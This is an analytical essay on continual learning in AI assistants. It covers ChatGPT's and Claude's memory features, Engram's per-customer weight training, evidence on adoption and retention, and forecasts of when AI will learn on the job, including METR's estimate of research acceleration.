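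OpenAI's solution was a background process that reads many past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. It can pick up a preference the user never asked it to save, and change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July" after the trip. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025, which worked alongside the saved list, and a stronger one in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved facts, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected services such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary, though it may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

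None of this requires a change to the model's weights. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train later models, but a separate setting controls that. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts.

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory, the success rate at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the rate for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These gains are large, but they don't measure how much better ChatGPT became at the user's work, which may only occasionally depend on what it remembers.

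Anthropic was more cautious with Claude's memory at first. VentureBeat reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had made it opt-in, and that Claude initially looked up old conversations only when asked. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were already storing past conversations and using them unprompted. As VentureBeat describes it, Gemini's feature was therefore also a store of text outside the model. When Anthropic extended memory to Pro and Max subscribers, users could see and edit everything Claude remembered about them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

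By 2026, memory was on by default for individual Claude users, but saving sensitive topics was off by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In business accounts, memory stayed off until each user turned it on. The consumer default moved Anthropic towards the arrangement its rivals already had.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a scheduled process for agents that companies build on Claude. It goes through past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns, and tidies up the notes. The patterns include recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have arrived at separately, and shared team preferences. The customer can let the process change the notes automatically or review the changes first. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts dreaming with the usual summaries, which cover only one conversation with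 one agent.

This is a small version of the pooling that Patel imagined, limited to written notes within one customer's account. If ten agents handle a building firm's invoices and three of them make the same mistake about retention payments, a single corrected note can help all ten. Anthropic's process, like OpenAI's, edits stored material and does not change the model, although its name suggests a sleeping brain strengthening its connections.

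### Start-ups that train weights for each customer

Engram, a start-up that launched publicly in June 2026, also uses the comparison with dreams, but for something quite different. Its co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe the system in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with one of Engram's investors. Engram turns a team's documents and its conversations with AI agents into training material, then uses it to train extra weights for that team, usually as an adapter added to a shared model. Between sessions, the model practises on this material and tests what it can do.

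Biderman and Lin want to keep notes. Biderman compares them to sticky notes on a desk, which are useful, but says people also come back to work each morning with a slightly better intuition of where to look. A search can find a document only if the agent knows what to search for. Lin adds that an employee may hear what a colleague is working on and remember a related project that nobody asked about. She thinks such associations can form only in weights. Her argument is plausible, but it needs testing against an agent whose notes include a good summary of everyone's projects.

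Biderman said he didn't think anyone knew what belongs in a model's weights and what belongs outside them. A hotel room number from last year should stay in a file, while a door code that someone uses every day is worth memorising. Most of a company's knowledge falls somewhere between these examples.

The founders' most concrete selling point is cost. Biderman said that a trained model could answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, because it wouldn't have to find and reread the same files. If training one team's adapter cost as much as processing 50 million tokens (an invented figure), saving 99,900 tokens a question would pay for the training after about 500 questions. A company with hundreds of staff might ask that many in a day, but a small firm that asked ten a day would need 50 working days, and might have to train again whenever its rules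 changed. This calculation leaves out the cost of serving a separate adapter to each team.

If Engram succeeds for this reason, adaptive models could spread even if they know a firm no better than an assistant that uses notes, because the extra cost *c* in the invasion condition would be negative for large customers. However, providers can also save money by reusing the processed form of a long document, and Lin accepted that this solves part of the problem.

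Biderman also criticised notes, saying that someone who spent every hour improving the notes and skills they gave a general model would gain little and would do better to wait for the next version. Mowshowitz gave much the same reason for customers' reluctance to invest in fine-tuning. The argument also applies to Engram, which has to offer customers enough benefit in the months before a better general model arrives. Engram also needs access to a model's weights, which is easiest with open models, so a customer may have to give up the strongest closed model or find a developer willing to cooperate.

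Investors put $98 million into Engram at a valuation of $600 million when it had 13 employees, according to Calcalist's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*. Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026) names Microsoft, Notion and Harvey, a legal AI company, as early partners. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Microsoft is running a pilot in its office software, while Engram is developing agents for large Notion workspaces and working with Harvey on models that find precedents in a law firm's past cases. These companies are interested enough to try the idea, but a pilot doesn't show that customers will renew.

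Other investors have funded similar work. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes Adaption Labs, which wants to build models that need less computing power and learn while in use. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* covers a company from Ohio State University. Its founder, Yu Su, says current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. An agent could meet NeoCognition's goal by keeping a better model of its surroundings without changing its weights, so not all of this money is a bet against models with fixed weights.

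Oak Lab is further from the market. Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found it, and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* lists an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, among the lab's long-term aims. Sutton's talks with Sequoia's partners about investing show some interest but are not a funding round. Oak Lab wants to replace the usual training method rather than add to it, so it may be years before customers can choose between its models and the usual kind.

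The three announced rounds total $188 million. That is a lot for companies with so few customers, though SpaceX paid more than 300 times as much for Cursor, which already had a popular product. The funding is evidence of variation in the market, so adaptive models will at least get a trial, but it is not yet evidence of selection for them.

### Adoption, retention and price

If customers were selecting for learning, they would choose assistants that have it, stay with them longer, or pay more for them.

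Cursor's A/B test is the best evidence of the first kind. Users kept more of the updated model's work and complained less, which gave Cursor a reason to keep the method. Cursor extended it from Tab to Composer, so the developer selected for continued learning even if customers never knew about it. But the test measured reactions to individual pieces of work, not whether anyone subscribed or stayed because of the updates.

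Cursor launched Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and sold a faster, equally intelligent version for six times as much, at $3 and $15. Cassano said that Composer was about ten times cheaper than models such as Claude Opus because it was narrowly specialised. So Cursor was charging for speed and competing on price, and if live training brought in more money, it did so by making the whole product slightly better.

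Anthropic at first gave memory only to paying users, in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI gave subscribers a fuller version than free users. This suggests that both companies thought memory would help sell subscriptions. But Anthropic made it free within about six months of the first launch. A company can't charge more for a feature that every rival gives away, even if people like it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) gives the reason for that decision. Claude gained many new users in early March, and Anthropic wanted to keep them. ChatGPT already had free memory, which put Claude's free version at a disadvantage. Anthropic clearly believed that memory would affect retention. But the new users had arrived before they could use it, so memory didn't attract them.

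OpenAI offered the background process to paying users for some time before giving free users a full version. It said this became possible only after it had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the earlier amount. In terms of the invasion condition, customers may have wanted the feature all along, but the cost, *c*, was too high to offer it to people who paid nothing.

The companies could check whether memory keeps customers with data they already have. Claude's memory reached Team and Enterprise users a month before Pro and Max users, and free users months later. ChatGPT's new system reached American subscribers first. If memory keeps customers, cancellations should fall in each group soon after it gets the feature, and not before. When OpenAI announced the changes to ChatGPT, it reported how well ChatGPT remembers but not whether people stay longer.

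### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to its November securities filing. Anthropic released Claude's memory features during the same twelve months, but the timing alone doesn't show that they contributed to the growth.

Customers were spending about twelve times as much on Anthropic's models as a year earlier. Those models did not change after release, so learning in weights can't explain any of this growth. Customers might have spent more on models that kept learning, but they increased their spending without them.

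Notes could have contributed to this growth, and a rough calculation suggests how much. Suppose Anthropic would have lost 5% of its revenue from existing customers every month without memory, and memory cut this to 4%. After a year it would keep 61% of that revenue instead of 54%, or about 13% more. If all of the $17 billion had benefited this much, revenue without memory would have been about $15 billion. The effect would actually be smaller, because most of the growth was recent and newer customers had had less time to leave. On these assumptions, memory would account for only a small part of the twelvefold rise in revenue.

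That calculation covers only retention, and memory might also have brought in new customers. But ChatGPT, a larger rival, already offered memory when Claude added it, and business users had to turn on Claude's version themselves. Meanwhile the models got much better, as measured by the Remote Labor Index. Better models are a simpler explanation for new customers than memory is.

The contribution of agent software to revenue is the hardest to isolate. A programmer who pays for Claude Code gets a strong model together with session summaries and files of project notes, and might not have bought either alone. If the notes made the model useful on long projects, some of the revenue is due to them, but no public breakdown shows how much. The figures suggest that fixed models with notes could sell extremely well. They can't show that customers preferred those to an adaptive model, because nobody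 was selling a comparable one.

### Stored memory and the cost of leaving

Memory can also keep customers for reasons that have little to do with better work. Suppose the joinery firm's assistant has learned 150 of the firm's rules, and the office manager would need three minutes to teach each one to a new assistant. Switching would take seven and a half hours, or about £190 at £25 an hour. If a rival were worth £10 a month more to the firm, it would take 19 months to recover that cost. The firm might well stay, even if the rival would eventually learn the rules just as well.

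Customers who switch assistants lose the memory their old one has built up, which economists call a switching cost. This gives every developer a reason to offer memory, whether or not it makes their assistant better than its rivals. If two companies add equally good memory at the same time, neither gains an advantage with new customers, but both lose fewer existing ones. A survey would then find that memory is widespread and customers stay longer, which would look like selection for assistants that do better work.

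People may even stay with a chatbot for memories that don't help them. Lin gave the example of a chatbot recommending bed sheets because the user had trained a model on a graphics chip the week before. She would prefer to keep personal and work memories apart. A user with years of chats might still be reluctant to leave them behind, even if they have never checked how often those chats improve an answer.

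Notes are fairly easy to move. When Anthropic gave free users memory, it also made it easier to import a history from ChatGPT by copying and pasting text. A company trying to win customers from a larger rival has good reason to do this. Anthropic also explains how to export memory from Claude. If the joinery firm can move its rules in ten minutes, the cost of leaving drops from £190 to about £4, and switching to a better rival pays for itself within the first month. An exported list may contain mistakes, as *MemShift* warns, so the office manager would be wise to read it first.

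An adapter would be much harder to take away, because weights trained for one company's model don't work in another's. The more a firm relied on lessons that existed only in those weights, the more it would have to teach again after switching. That dependence might make adaptive models attractive to sellers, but careful buyers would avoid them because of it. Biderman hopes that workers will one day take some of their AI's skills to a new job without taking their employer's secrets, but it is hard to see how anyone would separate the two inside a set of weights. A firm can protect itself more simply by keeping its own copy of every correction, which it could use to train the next assistant or write notes for it.

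## How soon deployed systems are expected to learn on the job

The corrections a firm saves today will be worth more if a model is released soon that can learn from them as an employee would. Since 2025, forecasters have given dates from 2026 to 2032 for such a model, but they don't all mean the same kind of learning.

### The forecasts and their wording

In June 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he would take an even bet on 2032 as the year when "AI learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would have to understand his preferences, his channel and his audience after six months as well as a human editor would. Patel saw no obvious way to build this into existing models, but he pointed out that seven years earlier, GPT-1 had only just come out.

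Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in a comment that he gave the same kind of learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He called this their only serious disagreement. He expected AI to become better than the best human programmers by early 2028, and research on algorithms to speed up from then on. Inventions that had seemed likely to take until 2032 would then arrive later in 2028.

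Kokotajlo had also worked on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of how AI might develop. He says the company in the scenario adds a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. The first version, in early 2027, is "janky", and better methods replace it around mid-2027.

People at Anthropic sounded more optimistic. Transformer quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". The quoted remark doesn't include a date or the evidence. Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but he didn't specify what would count as a satisfying solution.

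Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change in the algorithms behind language models and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. That estimate is hard to convert into years, because five papers could appear in one year or in ten. The title of his interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, suggests that he expected progress to be slow, though AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a broader goal than learning on the job.

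### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Kokotajlo accepted Patel's definition, so their disagreement is real, but it is smaller than the four years between their dates suggest. If Patel thought success was equally likely in every year until it happened, starting from mid-2025, his even odds by the end of 2032 would imply about a 28% chance by the end of 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Patel would probably have said more than 28%, because he expected progress to slow after 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought chips, electricity and money would all run short if this continued into the next decade.

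The dates from Dwarkesh Patel and *AI 2027* are even closer for a weaker kind of learning. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sketched what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a week, then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, the developer trains what the AI learned into the base model, so every other user benefits. Patel gave no odds for this scenario, but it resembles the regular fine-tuning in *AI 2027*, and the two dates are less than a year apart.

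Both accounts describe a shared model that the developer retrains quickly on its customers' work, as Cursor already does with Composer. They differ by four years on when a model would learn one employer's ways as fast as a new recruit does.

A forecast can also come true for a large company long before it does for a small one. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, estimates that a provider needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of its chips with a model like DeepSeek V3. A large company with its own full set of weights might generate that many, but one person with their own might use the chips over a hundred times less efficiently. Adapters would narrow this gap if they could hold enough of what the model learns. If they couldn't, the joinery firm might be unable to afford AI that learns on the job even after large companies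 were using it.

### Forecasts due by December 2026

The table includes two forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in August scored her predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence (2026). It also includes a forecast about tax returns that Douglas and Trenton Bricken made on Patel's podcast in 2025.

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Not met, unless notes count |
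| Douglas and Bricken: an agent does a user's taxes when asked | End of 2026 | Unclear |
| Cotra (80% likely): AI plays a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | End of 2026 | Met by June |
| Cotra (20% likely): AI plays Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | End of 2026 | Not met by mid-August |
| *AI 2027*: weekly, then daily fine-tuning on real work | 2027 | Not yet due, though Cursor has done it for one coding model |
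| Patel: a week's work trained into the base model | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo: learning like a person's, even odds | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Patel: the same, even odds | 2032 | Not yet due |
| Amodei and Karpathy | No date | Cannot be scored |

Douglas's forecast is the most important one due this year. If saved notes count as learning, it was already true when he made it, because ChatGPT and Claude could both carry memories between conversations by the end of 2025. He presumably meant something new, and there were three new developments in 2026. Cursor's five-hour training loop for Composer gives every user the same updates. Background processes now tidy up notes, but they don't change the model's weights. Engram's system has separate weights for each team, but its early partners are still trying it out.

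Patel wrote in June that no deployed model had learned different things for different users. Engram launched publicly that month, so the statement may need qualifying, but nobody has shown that a customer's copy of any model learns as fast as an employee. Douglas's forecast is best judged to have failed, though its wording would let him disagree. Anthropic may also have a better system that it hasn't released. According to Patel, it used its Mythos model internally for four months before selling it, so a developer's staff could be using a model that learns on the job months before any customer is.

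This failure is little evidence of who is right about the later dates. On the same assumption of equal chances each year, Patel's odds imply a 13% chance of success by the end of 2026 and Kokotajlo's about 26%, so neither would have expected it by now. If anything, Kokotajlo's estimate for this period would have been lower than 26%, because he expected the breakthrough to follow faster research.

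The tax forecast tests whether an agent can work reliably for hours or days, not whether it gets better at the job by the following year. The agent has to search through emails and online orders, ask people for missing invoices, decide which bills are business expenses, and submit the form. Patel bet against the 2026 date and gave even odds on 2028 for an agent that could do his own business's taxes as well as a good manager could in a week. In June 2026 he still thought progress on using computers was surprisingly slow, and suggested this was because Amazon would block a thousand copies of an agent from practising the same checkout on its website.

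Cotra chose games because they show how well a model learns within one long session. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Slay the Spire 2 was harder. In the results she found, an agent with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels up. She judged that AI had reached her milestones across all subjects about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her game results are good evidence that in-context learning has improved, but a fixed model's weights don't change from one game to the next.

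### Gradual improvement in memory and retraining

Developers could meet these dates by continuing to improve what they already do. John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, discussed this on Patel's podcast in September. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report by 张 on the discussion, the three expect the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. They think continual learning will really be solved only at that point.

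O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, a model trained to imitate good examples starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model keeps those abilities but gains little new knowledge. Millidge added that a base model eventually stops improving no matter how long the developer trains it, which is why companies still build new ones. Hourly updates would therefore need a better training method as well as faster engineering.

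If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might learn a job without any change to its weights. Patel's June 2026 essay uses Llama 3 70B to show why this takes so much memory. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, so it stores about 0.075 bits per training token. In use, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so keeping it in context would require 320 GB, more than twice the space the weights take up.

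Newer designs compress this stored material, and Patel thinks the architecture is less of an obstacle than working out how to turn one session into a useful change to the weights. He prefers on-policy self-distillation to training a model to reproduce the whole transcript, since people don't get better at their jobs by memorising every word of every day. In self-distillation, the developer takes the model as it is at the end of a long session and trains the base model to make the same predictions without having seen the session. This requires no automatic grader, and the base model gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

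Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a similar method, SDPO, which on its own slightly lowered the average success rate. Their model was small and had few tasks to learn from, so a larger one might do better. But the result makes the end of 2027 look early for a product that depends on this method.

Patel's other idea is for the model to practise in simulations it builds for itself. He calls this dreaming, but unlike the features that Anthropic and OpenAI sell under that name, it would change the model's weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel calls the idea speculative. The joinery firm's assistant could not discover the fuel rule by imagining the firm,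 but after one correction it could practise applying the rule to a thousand imaginary receipts.

### Faster research that finds a better learner

Kokotajlo's date depends on a different route, in which fixed models get so good at AI research that they invent the learner. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) works through this argument in most detail. An intelligence explosion here means that AI improves AI software, which then improves itself faster still. Forethought expects roughly the following steps:

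1. Developers train models on code, experiments and research tasks until the models can do AI research as well as people can.
2. These models improve the algorithms inside a data centre. They still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, but they make up for it with speed, knowledge and numbers.
3. They search for a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, and test it on digital tasks unlike the ones they used to develop it.
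4. The company puts the new learner to work in the economy, where it learns particular jobs from real data.

Forethought argues that a learning method developed on coding problems might also work in an office, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Researchers invented the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people use it to learn string theory.

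Step 4 could be quick if people cooperate. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. It would learn knowledge specific to one position more slowly, because it would have to shadow the person who holds it. Many companies would also refuse to hand over data that gives them an advantage. Forethought expects some to accept deals in which the trained AI works only for them, and expects competition to put pressure on the rest. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

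Forethought accepts that missing data will slow the early stages of the explosion. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, so models that learn inefficiently will be bad at using it. Developers could have AI write the missing material, though this would take resources. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also concedes that a shortage of computing power could prevent the explosion.

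This order of events fits Greenblatt's guess that AI will automate AI research before it matches people's sample efficiency. In the meantime, models could get very good through tricks such as learning something once and deploying it in many copies. If he and Forethought are right, the first good on-the-job learner might come from a lab that had never sold a weaker version, and customers' earlier choices would have had little influence on its development.

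Nathan Lambert doubts the second and third steps. In Lambert (2026), *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". O'Neill similarly worried that progress might need a new kind of system, which today's models may be unable to invent. Lambert also thinks good ideas will matter more as the engineering gets easier, which leaves open whether people with such tools could find the learner themselves.

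The timing depends largely on whether researchers can measure learning well enough for a machine to improve it. Patel argued on 24 November that they can, using measures such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. An automated researcher could run that test thousands of times without any office data. It couldn't so easily test whether an editor understood Patel's audience after six months, so it might produce an AI that learns games very quickly but still misses what people at work leave unsaid.

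### METR's estimate and the AI Futures Project's update

The best evidence that the second route has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's estimate that the pace doubled applies to well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

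*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, using a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

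Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

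The update gives forecasts for two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

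Neither milestone tests continual learning. The update's main methods extrapolate trends in research judgement, in how much AI speeds up researchers, and in how much of Anthropic's research AI does, none of which measures whether a model gets better at a job by doing it. The second milestone does imply such learning, because an AI could hardly replace every white-collar worker without learning each employer's habits. So the forecasters are assuming that learning on the job, or a good enough substitute, will follow soon after automated research.

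*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to this assumption. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is about automating AI research and does not cover whether automated researchers can get the data they need in other fields. Someone who already thought this data would be the obstacle therefore has no reason to change their mind. He also suspects that some of the acceleration comes from more computing for experiments, as opposed to training. This is a fair criticism of the forecast for 2027, though Forethought tries to supply the missing step from AI research to other fields.

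A rough calculation shows how much METR's figure could matter if it did apply to learning. Suppose that, at the pace when Patel made his forecast, the necessary research would take six more years from the end of 2026 and finish at the end of 2032. At twice that pace, it would finish at the end of 2029. At 1.4 times the pace it would finish in the spring of 2031, and at 1.1 times in the middle of 2032. To meet Kokotajlo's original date, research would have to average three times the old pace for the next two years. The calculation leaves out the further acceleration that Kokotajlo would expect.

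These forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best programmers in early 2028 when he answered Patel. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his estimate for a similar milestone, a fully automated coder, was late 2029 by the end of 2025 and mid-2028 by April 2026. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. Kokotajlo's date for learning on the job depends on this chain of events, so it is at least as uncertain.

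Others drew weaker conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected rather than only possible.

### Whether Patel's 2032 date has moved

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz, and Patel's own essay of 13 November confirms this. Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said at least most of a decade. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that expert-level AI in every field could follow "as early as next year". He cites METR's report and Anthropic's statement that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

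Patel explains how his view has changed in the opening of the essay, but he doesn't revise the 2032 bet or mention learning on the job there. Still, his new forecast is hard to reconcile with the old one. An AI that matched the best human video editors in every respect would pass his six-month test, so he has in effect moved the date to 2030 or earlier. The shift may be larger than two years, since 2032 was an even bet and he now expects it by 2030.

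He still thinks today's models cannot learn on the job. But on 24 November he expected a year of automated research to bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and to produce systems that are generally capable in the way people are.

Kokotajlo's implied date has moved too. When he appeared with Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he expected superintelligence in 2027, which would presumably include learning on the job. Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. If that included new games, it would be a good public test of how fast a model learns within a session, but not of whether it remembers anything the following week.
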